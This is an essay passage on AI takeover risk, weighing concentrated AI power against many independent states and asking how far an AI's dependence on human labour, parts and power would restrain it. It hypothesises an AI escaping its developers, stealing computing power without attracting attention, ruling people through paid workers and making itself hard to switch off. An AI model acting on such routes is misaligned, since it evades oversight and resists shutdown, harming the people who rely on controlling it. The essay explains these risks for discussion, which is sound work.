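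Which of these worlds is better depends on whether people could recover. If the disaster were a recession, most people would probably prefer the AI. If it were a famine, the 50 countries could send food to one another, while a world with a single policy might have nobody left who could help. Bostrom makes the same point about a singleton that turns bad: "All the eggs are in one basket." His warning also applies to a well-intentioned singleton that makes a mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about one company's AI agent controlling almost every consumer device, and regard the concentration of power as a bigger problem than the accident it might cause.

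### What an AI would still need from people

An AI that depends on people has a reason not to destroy them. Its computers need electricity, cooling, spare parts and eventually new chips, and people still run most of the mines, factories and power stations that provide these. Amodei's powerful AI has no body. It can order materials and give instructions through a computer, but people can refuse to carry out its requests. Even an AI that escaped its developers would have to pay somebody for computing power, or steal it without attracting attention.

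This restraint is stronger against killing people than against ruling them, since rulers have always depended on the people they rule. An AI could pay its workers well, and many might not know whom they were working for. If it ran hospitals and food deliveries, people could come to depend on it and might hesitate to switch it off even after they stopped trusting it. In the fictional takeover in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the AI needs people's labour until robots can replace them.

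Once robots could build and repair the machines it needed, an AI would no longer have this reason to keep people alive. Nobody knows how long that would take, and robot factories also need mines, chemicals and thousands of specialised parts. Until then, the AI's dependence on people would restrain it only if it understood how much it needed them. If it mistakenly closed the only mine producing a metal used in its chips, it would eventually harm itself, but also everyone whose hospitals and power stations relied on that metal.
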